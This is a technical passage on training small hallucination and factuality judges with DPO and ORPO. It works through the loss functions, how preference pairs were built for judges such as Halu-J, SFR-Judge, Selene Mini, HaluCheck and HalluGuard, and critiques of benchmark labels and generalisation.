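$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

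where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually after SFT. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards unusual outputs that the reward model scores unreliably.

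This procedure needs several models and keeps generating new outputs during training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it, starting from the known solution to the problem above:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

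$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The next step uses the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. It assumes that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $Z(x)$ term, which cancels. The DPO loss is the negative log of the probability that remains, with the model in training in place of the ideal one:

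$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the log-probability of the chosen output under the model being trained, minus its log-probability under the reference model. $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected output. This loss needs no reward model and no new outputs during training. The KL penalty is no longer a separate term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that it remains implicit through the reference model.

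The theory behind preference training doesn't quite fit factuality judges, because the Bradley–Terry model describes people who sometimes choose the worse output, whereas a judge's developer usually picks the preferred output using a fixed label. With fixed labels, the loss keeps falling as the model separates the two outputs further, so the developer has to limit training in other ways, such as a low learning rate or few passes through the data.

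### One pair in numbers

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Relative to the reference model, training has raised the log-probability of the chosen output by 2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely. It has lowered that of the rejected output by 3, to about a twentieth of its earlier probability. The quantity inside $\sigma$, called the margin, is

$$0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$$

and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.474. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693.

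The gradients show how DPO differs from SFT. If $m$ is the margin, the two gradients for one example are

$$\nabla L_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

SFT only makes the chosen output more likely. DPO also makes the rejected output less likely, and it gives each pair a weight, $\sigma(-m)$, that shrinks as the model learns to separate the two outputs and the margin $m$ grows. The pair above has a weight of 0.38. If the model ranked the two outputs in the wrong order, with a margin of −0.5, the weight would be 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

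$\beta$ determines how soon a pair counts as learned. The table compares three values of $\beta$ for the same changes in log-probability, +2 and −3.

| $\beta$ | Margin | Loss | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.08 |

At 0.5, this pair has little weight left in training, and the model stays close to the reference. The pair keeps nearly its full weight at 0.01, so the model can move much further from the reference.

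In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on SFR-Judge, a general-purpose judge from Salesforce. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version further on 12,500 pairs made from RAGTruth, with values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.7. Lower values gave better results on ContextualJudgeBench, where a judge compares two answers based on supplied documents, but slightly reduced general ability. At 0.01, the judge scored 55.6% on the benchmark, about the same as OpenAI's o1 at 55.3%.

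DPO can make the chosen output less likely during training, a side effect that matters for judges. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs. If the chosen output's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected output's falls by 6, the gap is still 5 and the loss is still 0.474. The lost probability goes to other outputs, which may be no better.

Developers often deal with this by adding the SFT loss for the chosen output:

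$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha L_{\text{SFT}}$$

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that Meta did this for Llama 3 to make training more stable. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes a judge trained with a small $\alpha$ to prevent over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues give a reason specific to judges. A rationale that reaches the right verdict is usually good enough to copy, but DPO requires only that the chosen output be better than the rejected one.

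Long rationales are also a problem for DPO. The log-probability of an output is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so DPO treats the whole rationale as good or bad, even if only one sentence in it is wrong. A variant called Step-DPO compares individual reasoning steps, but none of the judges described below uses it.

### Pairs from real attempts

A developer can get preference pairs by having a model judge the same claim many times and sorting the attempts by verdict. Wang, Chern and colleagues (2024) used this method to train Halu-J, a 7-billion-parameter judge, on its own attempts. Halu-J takes a claim and several pieces of evidence, sorts the evidence by relevance, discusses it, and labels the claim true, false or neutral.

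Halu-J's training claims were adapted from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to make a new dataset called ME-FEVER. Each claim comes with two unrelated passages and others written by GPT-4-Turbo to be either on topic but uninformative, or deliberately misleading. For example, the claim that the Aegean Sea is far from the Black Sea has eight passages, and only one settles it, by stating that straits connect the two seas. Mistral-7B, the base model for Halu-J, wrote that the seas are close together but still judged the claim true.

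Training took two stages:

1. The judge learned by SFT from about 3,800 rationales. GPT-4-Turbo had written them after seeing the correct labels.
2. The judge ruled on another 709 claims 30 times each, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. For each claim, a rationale with the right verdict became the chosen output and one with the wrong verdict became the rejected output.

This method can't make a pair from a claim on which all 30 verdicts agree, so it concentrates on claims where the judge's verdicts differ and misses those the judge always gets wrong. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* also makes pairs from a judge's own attempts, and favours questions that GPT-4o failed to answer correctly and consistently. A 0.6-billion-parameter judge from 2026 is also trained on its own mistakes.

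SFR-Judge builds its preference pairs from a teacher model's judgments rather than the student's own. The teacher, Llama-3.1-70B, evaluated each item 20 times, and each pair combined a judgment that matched the known label with one that didn't. The teacher's mistakes may differ from the student's, but the developer can generate all the pairs once and use them to train students of several sizes. Wang and colleagues trained versions with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters.

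SFR-Judge learns four tasks. It rates a response from 1 to 5, picks the better of two responses, answers a yes-or-no question about a response, and reconstructs a response from its evaluation. Factuality checking is a yes-or-no question, and the training data for it include RAGTruth and HaluEval. The full set has 680,000 pairs of three kinds:

| Kind of pair | Approximate number | Chosen output | Rejected output |
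|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale and verdict | 476,000 | Teacher's attempt with the right verdict | Teacher's attempt with the wrong verdict |
| Verdict only | 102,000 | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
| Reconstruction | 102,000 | The original response | Attempt by Llama-3.1-8B to reconstruct it |

The verdict-only pairs put the whole training signal on the few tokens that state the verdict. The reconstruction pairs are meant to teach the judge what kind of response gets a given evaluation.

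Sorting attempts by verdict can reward bad reasoning, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Suppose a model judges the airline summary "unsupported" for the mistaken reason that Trippler never mentioned the weather. The verdict is right, so this output could become the chosen one, and both DPO and the added SFT loss would then make the model more likely to produce it.

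Wang and colleagues did not check whether the teacher's rationales agreed with their verdicts, but they did have GPT-4 check the rationales that the trained judges wrote. GPT-4 accepted 83% of the individual statements from the 8-billion-parameter version, about the same as for a set of human-written critiques, and 93% of those from the largest version.

### Mistakes written to order

Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter judge from the company Atla, was trained on pairs of correct and deliberately wrong judgments. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes how a model wrote a rationale for the correct verdict and another for a wrong one. For a yes-or-no question, the wrong verdict is the opposite of the label. On a five-point scale, it is two points from the true score. This method gives a pair for every labelled example, including those that a model would always judge correctly when sampled.

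Atla trained Selene Mini on 577,000 examples it made from 16 public datasets, using the combined DPO and SFT loss with $\alpha$ set to 1. Like SFR-Judge, Selene Mini was trained partly on pairs without rationales, which make up 30% of the total.

Atla used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, to score the examples in four of the largest datasets, and dropped those with low scores. It tested this filter by comparing judges trained on samples of equal size, one selected by ArmoRM and one random. Selecting with ArmoRM produced clearly better judges for some datasets and made little difference for others. Atla also trained on each dataset separately before deciding whether to include it.

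Atla also filtered for rationales that didn't match their verdicts, which made up only 0.8% of the chosen outputs but 23.7% of the rejected ones. A model told to defend a wrong verdict may well end up arguing for the right one. Atla used this filter only to remove inconsistent chosen outputs. If the inconsistent rejected outputs stayed in, DPO was lowering the probability of some sound reasoning because a wrong verdict followed it. Even so, Atla found a mismatch in only about 0.1% of 3,000 evaluations by the finished judge.

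### True and false answers

Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, trained 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of HaluCheck from Llama 3.2, using a different kind of preference pair. The prompt contains a question, its context and an instruction to detect hallucinations. The chosen output is a true answer, and the rejected output is an invented false one.

One question is whether induction chemotherapy has a role in treating a cancer of the nose and throat. The true answer begins by saying that the evidence isn't conclusive, while the false answer states that the treatment "plays a critical role" in reducing the risk that the cancer spreads.

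HaluCheck's preference pairs contrast answers rather than verdicts, so training makes the model more likely to give true answers. Its job, however, is to decide whether someone else's answer is a hallucination. Knowing the right answer should help, but the training never directly rewards the right verdict, and the DPO loss doesn't set how readily the judge should flag an answer.

Pandit and colleagues took 9,000 pairs from MedHallu, a dataset of medical questions, and 8,000 from HaluEval. They then arranged the pairs from easy to hard, an approach called curriculum learning:

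1. MiniCheck, the small classifier from 2024, estimates the probability that the context supports each false answer.
2. The program discards false answers that score below 0.25, because they are too easy to spot.
3. It sorts the rest from the lowest score to the highest.
4. Training follows that order, so the most convincing falsehoods come last.

The false answer about chemotherapy scores 43%. When Pandit and colleagues simply asked a model the same question and kept its failed answer, that answer scored 24%. The curriculum's ordering relies on MiniCheck's scores. A high score can mean that a falsehood is subtle or that an answer labelled false is actually supported, so the hardest part of the curriculum may contain more label errors than the rest.

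### A small model as the bad example

HalluGuard, a 4-billion-parameter judge built on Qwen3-4B, gets its preference pairs from two models of very different sizes. Its developers selected 86,024 web documents. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each one in one of 18 styles, such as a report, an interview or a letter, and then wrote a claim for it. Half of the claims are supported, a quarter contradict the document, and a quarter add something that the document doesn't mention. In one example, the document reports that Apple's shares reached a record after strong international sales, and the claim adds that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets was partly responsible.

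Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B both judge each claim. The larger model's output becomes the chosen one and the smaller model's the rejected one. Two filters remove doubtful pairs:

- If Qwen3-32B's verdict disagrees with the label, the pair is dropped. This leaves 83,020 pairs.
- Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large 2 each choose the better output without knowing which is which. Both have to pick the larger model's output, which leaves 75,360 pairs.

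Two people checked 100 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 75, and in 71 of those they preferred the chosen output.

Neither filter requires the rejected verdict to be wrong. If the two models reach the same verdict, the pair contrasts only their reasoning and style. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on a general judge, uses a related method in which the chosen outputs come from a stronger teacher and the rejected ones come from the judge in training or a weaker model.

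An experiment with SFR-Judge suggests that a stronger model is a better source of bad examples than a weaker one. Wang and colleagues compared rejected outputs from their 70-billion-parameter teacher with those from an 8-billion-parameter model. The teacher's more plausible mistakes produced a better judge, with an average accuracy of 85.5% on yes-or-no tasks, compared with 84.5% for the weaker model's. HalluGuard's rejected outputs come from a far smaller model, so a student could learn to recognize many of them by their style.

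HalluGuard doesn't use DPO. Its method is odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Jiwoo Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024. ORPO combines SFT and preference training in a single stage and has no reference model, which saves memory. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

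where $P(y)$ is the model's average probability per token for the output (a geometric mean) and $\lambda$ is the weight of the preference term, which HalluGuard's developers set to 0.1. If $P$ is 0.6 for the chosen output and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 1. The part after $\lambda$ is then $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51. Without a reference model, ORPO relies on its SFT term to keep the model from drifting away from sensible outputs.

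### How much the pairs added

To measure what preference training adds, a developer needs to train another judge on the same material with SFT alone, because a comparison with the untrained model also includes the effect of the new data. Three of the five projects tested an SFT-only version.

| Judge | Test | Starting model | SFT only | With pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halu-J, 7 billion | ME-FEVER, accuracy | 78% | 90% | 91% |
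| Halu-J, 7 billion | HaluEval, accuracy | 57% | 65% | 65% |
| SFR-Judge, 8 billion | LLM-AggreFact and InfoBench, mean accuracy | 82.4% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| Selene Mini, 8 billion | LLM-AggreFact, accuracy | 75.6% | Not reported | 77.8% |
| HaluCheck, 3 billion | MedHallu, accuracy | 56.6% | Not reported | 78.2% |
| HalluGuard, 4 billion | LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy | 73.8% | 48.1% | 75.7% |

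Nearly all of Halu-J's improvement came from SFT. The extra point from DPO on ME-FEVER amounts to about 12 of the 1,238 test claims, which could easily be chance. Accuracy also rose by a point on ANLI and didn't change on the other four datasets. Wang and colleagues also found slightly better rationales, which GPT-4-Turbo rated 83.9 out of 100 on average, up from 82.6. But the preference stage used no more than 709 claims and a learning rate a hundredth of the peak rate in SFT, so Halu-J is weak evidence about what DPO could do with more data.

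SFR-Judge provides the best evidence for adding preference pairs. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the average on yes-or-no tasks by 0.4 points, and the full method added another 2.6. The two less common kinds of pair both seem to help, since removing the verdict-only pairs lowered the average to 84.3% and removing the reconstruction pairs lowered it to 84.8%.

Only half of that average measures factuality; the other half comes from InfoBench, which tests whether a response follows its instructions. Wang and colleagues give no separate LLM-AggreFact score for the SFT-only version. Atla measured the starting model at 75.6% on LLM-AggreFact, and the finished SFR-Judge scores 78.0%. The whole method therefore raised the factuality score by about 2.4 points, and the preference pairs probably account for most of that.

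Preference pairs made a much bigger difference when the judge had to choose between two responses. Accuracy on this task rose from 71.3% to 73.2% with SFT and to 80.9% with the full method. One possible reason is that the starting model was already fairly good at yes-or-no questions.

SFR-Judge's size hardly affected its factuality score. On LLM-AggreFact, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 78.6% and the 8-billion-parameter version 78.0%, compared with 78.1% for GPT-4o. These are plain accuracies on the original ten datasets, so they aren't comparable with the balanced accuracies of MiniCheck or HalluGuard. A judge that marked every claim as supported would get about 60% on the pooled test claims.

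Selene Mini's 2.2-point gain on the same benchmark is about as large as SFR-Judge's. But Atla didn't test an SFT-only version, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the pairs, the filtering or the 16 datasets. Selene Mini improved more on FinanceBench, where experts had labelled answers to questions about company filings, with 71.7% accuracy compared with the starting model's 66.4%.

### HalluGuard's failed control

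According to *HalluGuard*, replacing ORPO with SFT lowered balanced accuracy by 27.6 points. This is weaker evidence for preference training than the size of the drop suggests, because the SFT-only judge scored 48.1%, worse than guessing and almost 26 points below Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning. SFT on a good teacher's outputs shouldn't normally do so much damage, and ORPO itself includes an SFT term for the same outputs.

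A likely explanation for Qwen3-0.6B's score of 35.0% on the benchmark is that it often broke the required output format. HalluGuard has to return its verdict and justification in a fixed data format, and its developers count any other output as wrong. A judge that often breaks the format can therefore score far below 50%, however well it judges claims. The paper doesn't report how many outputs were malformed, so it's unclear how much of the 27.6-point gain came from better judgement and how much from better formatting.

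The 1.9-point gain over the starting model is better established, but it combines the effects of the new data and the preference training. Most of it came from two datasets. Balanced accuracy rose by 11.2 points on WiCE, which is small, and by 8.8 on ClaimVerify. The average gain across the other nine datasets was about 0.1 points, and the score on one of them, AggreFact-CNN, fell by 3.8.

On RAGTruth, HalluGuard detected 984 hallucinations and missed 282, but it also raised 1,396 false alarms. Nearly 60% of its warnings were therefore wrong, even though its balanced accuracy was 84.0%.

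Removing the filter that used two outside models lowered HalluGuard's score by only 0.4 points. When HalluGuard gave its verdict without reasoning first, the score fell by 8.1 points, and by 21.8 on RAGTruth. SFR-Judge lost only 0.4 points on yes-or-no tasks when it skipped the rationale. This may be because its training included verdict-only pairs, while HalluGuard's training outputs always included reasoning.

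### HaluCheck's scores

Pandit and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the judge flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The published figures imply that about half of the answers in each test are false, so a judge that flagged every answer as false would have a precision of about 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.667.

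| Judge | MedHallu F1 | HaluEval F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.108 | 0.366 |
| HaluCheck, 1 billion | 0.664 | 0.611 |
| Flags every answer | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.499 | 0.726 |
| HaluCheck, 3 billion | 0.759 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.862 |

The 3-billion-parameter judge slightly beat GPT-4o on MedHallu but was well behind on HaluEval. Its precision was about 0.85 on both tests, but based on its scores, it missed roughly three in ten hallucinations.

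The smaller judge, Llama 3.2, improved much less than its F1 score suggests. On MedHallu, its F1 rose sixfold, but its accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 52.7%. The scores imply that it flagged fewer than one answer in ten before training and more than nine in ten afterwards. This could happen when training contrasts answers without controlling how readily the judge flags them.

The paper also reports inconsistent scores for this judge. The text gives F1 scores on MedHallu of 0.711 for the judge and 0.366 for Llama 3.2, but the results table gives 0.664 and 0.108, and lists 0.366 as Llama's score on HaluEval.

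HaluCheck's gains can't be attributed to DPO without an SFT-only version for comparison. Pandit and colleagues did test whether the type of rejected answer mattered. A 3-billion-parameter judge trained on ordinary failed answers had an F1 of 0.691 on MedHallu. The paper reports HaluCheck's score as 0.729 in that comparison but 0.759 in the main results, so training on invented falsehoods instead raised F1 by about either 4 or 7 points.

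The curriculum seems to matter more. When Pandit and colleagues selected the rejected answers at random, the 3-billion-parameter judge scored 0.694 on MedHallu and 0.631 on HaluEval. Llama 3.2 without fine-tuning scored higher on HaluEval, at 0.726. DPO on these pairs can therefore make a judge worse, and the result depends heavily on which pairs are used and in what order.

HaluCheck generalized only weakly to other material. After training on MedHallu alone, the 3-billion-parameter judge scored 0.627 on HaluEval, again below the untrained model. The version trained on both datasets averaged 59.2% accuracy on three HaluBench question sets it had not seen in training, compared with 54.6% for Llama 3.2. About half of the answers in that benchmark are wrong.

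## 2024–2025: doubts about generalisation and benchmark labels

While small judges were catching up with GPT-4 and GPT-4o on benchmarks, researchers questioned what the scores meant. Some argued that fine-tuning turns a language model into a narrow classifier that works only on material like its training data. Others found that many benchmark labels are wrong or debatable, so a lead of a few points may not mean that a judge is more accurate.

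### Judges outside their own tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four general-purpose judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM and PandaLM pick the better of two answers, Prometheus grades one answer at a time, and Auto-J does both. Each had done well on a test built by its own developers, so Huang and colleagues ran each judge on the others' tests. The last column below is a correlation with reference grades, and the others are percentages of correct choices.

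| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

The biggest drops come from a change of format. The scores shown for Prometheus on the first three tests come from grading each answer separately. When it had to choose between two answers directly, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test was only 24.6%. Auto-J, which was trained to compare answers, beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. GPT-4 has an advantage on JudgeLM's and Prometheus's tests because it supplied their labels.

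Huang and colleagues tested factuality judgements on HaluEval. Auto-J was right on 58% of the question-answering items, 53% of the summaries and 63% of the dialogues, while GPT-4 scored 73%, 72% and 85%. Prometheus did no better than guessing. Auto-J scored slightly higher with its original prompt than with one rewritten to ask about factuality, so it had apparently stopped responding to changes in its instructions. Neither Auto-J nor Prometheus had been trained specifically to check facts. The results show that editing the prompt won't turn a judge of general quality into a factuality judge, but they are weak evidence of how a judge like MiniCheck would do on unfamiliar documents.

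Huang and colleagues also trained three models on the same data: a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts, the same model with a classification layer, and a DeBERTa classifier a twentieth of the size. The models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively on JudgeLM's test, and agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4. Huang and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned judge is essentially a task-specific classifier. The agreement alone is weak evidence of overfitting, since models that had learned the task properly would also agree.

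LLMBar's adversarial tests pair a correct answer with a wrong one that is more fluent or detailed. The four published judges chose the correct answer in 17% to 47% of cases, depending on the judge and the test, while GPT-4 did so in 64% to 77%. Guessing would give 50%.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in judges that find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. Models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on one set of labels, found the labelled step in at least 310 of 311 records they hadn't trained on. These results depended on where the records stopped. When the records continued further, with the faulty step unchanged, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 points, although it started from a much lower score.

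### New models and new questions

The models under evaluation change even if the task stays the same. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges trained on older models' answers could evaluate answers from newer models. They used competition mathematics problems and, separately, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, all with known answers.

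The answering models fell into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems per attempt, and a strong, mostly newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. GPT-4o wrote the training rationales. A judge got credit only if it chose the right answer with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

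The table shows how the two 8-billion-parameter judges did on strong models' answers to the mathematics problems. Only the last column uses questions from the training set, and the answers to those questions are new.

| Judge and method | Before training | Trained on weak models' answers | Trained on strong models' answers | Trained on strong answers, familiar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 27.8% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 46.4% |
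| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 27.8% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 27.8% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 65.2% |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 29.1% | 41.9% | 43.9% | 43.3% |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 29.1% | 54.9% | 59.2% | 64.7% |
| Ministral-8B, both | 29.1% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 67.3% |

Most of what the judges learned from weak models' answers also applied to strong models' answers. Training Ministral-8B on weak models' answers with DPO raised its score on strong models' answers by about 26 points, and training it on strong models' answers instead added another 4. The largest additional gain from using strong models' answers was 7.6 points, for Ministral-8B trained with both losses.

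Singh and colleagues put more weight on another comparison, in which every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on answers from strong models than on answers from weak ones. But untrained judges also did worse on the strong models' answers, by 3 to 5 points, so part of the drop occurred because those answers were harder to judge.

Familiar questions had a clearer effect. Judges trained with DPO or with both losses scored 3 to 6 points higher on questions they had seen in training, although the answers were new. Before training, they scored about the same on seen and unseen questions. SFT produced smaller differences, but usually lower scores as well. A benchmark that shares questions or documents with a judge's training data can therefore overstate how well the judge will do elsewhere.

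Retraining on newer models' answers seldom made the judges much worse on older ones. One extra pass over the newer answers, which needs less compute than full retraining, gave mixed results. Singh and colleagues write that it nearly closed the gap with full retraining for two of their three judges. Their published scores on new questions don't support this for Ministral-8B, which stayed at about 55%, compared with 59% after full retraining.

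None of these tests gave the judge a source document. Judging a competition proof takes mathematical skill, and a small judge may be unable to spot a stronger model's mistakes. Checking a claim against a document depends less on who wrote the claim, so the losses may be smaller. In these tests, the losses were smaller on the multiple-choice questions than on the mathematics. The text in the main factuality benchmarks is too old to show how large the loss is with current models.

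### When a narrow judge is enough

The best reply to the generalisation objection is that a factuality judge only has to judge factuality, so it doesn't matter that MiniCheck can't grade an essay or follow new instructions. Huang and colleagues partly concede this, noting that task-specific models remain useful because they are cheap and are accurate on material similar to their training data.

They also proposed a cascade, in which the small judge decides the cases where its confidence is high and GPT-4 handles the rest. They measured confidence using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. They subtracted the base model's entropy from the fine-tuned judge's to isolate the confidence that came from fine-tuning. Sending the least confident half of the cases to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average over four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's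 78.9%. Sending a random half would have given about 74%.

The reply holds when the format is fixed and the documents and claims resemble those the judge has learned to handle. A small judge can handle a fairly wide range of both. For example, the 770-million-parameter version of MiniCheck averaged within a point of GPT-4 across ten varied datasets.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model separately for each of several datasets. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval's artificial errors but only 0.67 on RAGTruth's real ones. On their dataset, TRIVIA+, it scored 0.73 with documents under 1,000 characters and 0.50 with those over 5,000. The score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge, fell less between the same two groups, from 0.71 to 0.62.

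Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found similar weaknesses in five leading factuality metrics across 11 datasets. The metrics disagreed with one another and were biased against text that was heavily paraphrased or drew on distant parts of a document. Godbole and Jia advise users to check a metric by hand on their own material before relying on it. A developer who can't do this has little basis for assuming that a narrow judge will work on that material.

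For a wider range of tasks, fine-tuning may not be worth the effort. *FairJudge* reports that its judge-specific training carries over to several evaluation settings, but *JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialised judges, some with 70 billion parameters, did not consistently beat general models on four benchmarks. In *SLMJury* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model with no judge training agreed with the reference verdicts 87.8% of the time across eight benchmarks, compared with 89.6% for the best 14-billion-parameter model.

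### Doubtful labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for errors in the benchmarks. They sampled the eleven datasets of LLM-AggreFact and three others: SciFact, on scientific claims; Hover, whose claims combine several Wikipedia pages; and CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data. They removed claims that nobody could verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and claims copied almost word for word from the document. This left 1,749 examples, about half of them supported.

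People could not recheck all of these, so Seo and colleagues narrowed them down:

1. Four large models judged every example and explained their verdicts. In 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini checked whether the explanations for those verdicts were complete, coherent and sound. Only 344 examples passed all three checks.
3. Two of the paper's authors read each of the 344 and decided whether the model's reasoning was right and whether the case was debatable. This took about four minutes per example.

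The annotators found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the sample), 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%) and 68 cases where the model was wrong. In one ambiguous case, whether the document supported the claim depended on knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. The annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the cases in the first round, so the boundary between a wrong label and an ambiguous one is uncertain.

Many of the doubtful labels were "unsupported". Of the 47 AggreFact-CNN examples with that label, at least 26 were relabelled or removed. Under the original labels, a judge that correctly accepted those claims would have been scored as having missed errors.

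Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases to make a benchmark called ClearFacts. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. All the models except MiniCheck-7B received instructions but no worked examples.

| Judge | Original labels | Rank | ClearFacts | Rank | Ambiguous cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
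| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 | 9.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 | 8.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 59.0 | 9 | 67.2 | 9 | 13.5 |

After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels, MiniCheck-7B went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind. The direction of this change is plausible, but the method favours large models. They rechecked a label only if a large model had disagreed with it, so every correction moved a label towards a large model's verdict. The annotators also read that model's reasoning before deciding. The ranking excludes the four models that flagged the examples, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and probably makes similar judgements.

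The selection also explains most of the low scores in the last column. A case entered that set only if a large model had contradicted its label, so similar models were bound to score badly. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently, and this may well contribute.

They also warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the sample. The figure could be too low even for the sample, since nobody checked the labels that all four models agreed with.

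### Better prompts for large models

Earlier studies had often compared small judges with large models that received only instructions. Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting), which raised GPT-4o's score on ClearFacts from 83.3 to 87.3 and o1's from 85.4 to 88.7, the highest score. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 67.2 to 73.9 but stayed well below the fine-tuned MiniCheck-7B's 81.2. Fine-tuning still helped at that size, but comparisons without worked examples had understated how well large models could perform.

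The gap was widest on claims that needed several steps of reasoning. On CoverBench, MiniCheck-7B trailed o1 by at least 15 points. Seo and colleagues therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter judge, ClearCheck, on longer chains of facts. A large model took a fact, such as "computers run programs", from a Wikipedia page, generated a question about it, and found the answer on another page. After repeating this, it combined the facts into one claim. Removing some of the pages or altering the claim produced examples of unsupported claims.

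ClearCheck scored 83.8, compared with 81.1 to 81.7 for the same model trained only on the ANLI entailment data. It scored the same whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first. Better training data narrowed the gap with few-shot o1, which was still about five points ahead.

### Summaries that split the detectors

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected hard cases for *FaithBench*. They ran five detectors, including TrueTeacher and GPT-4o, on summaries by ten language models and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed garbled passages, 660 summaries remained.

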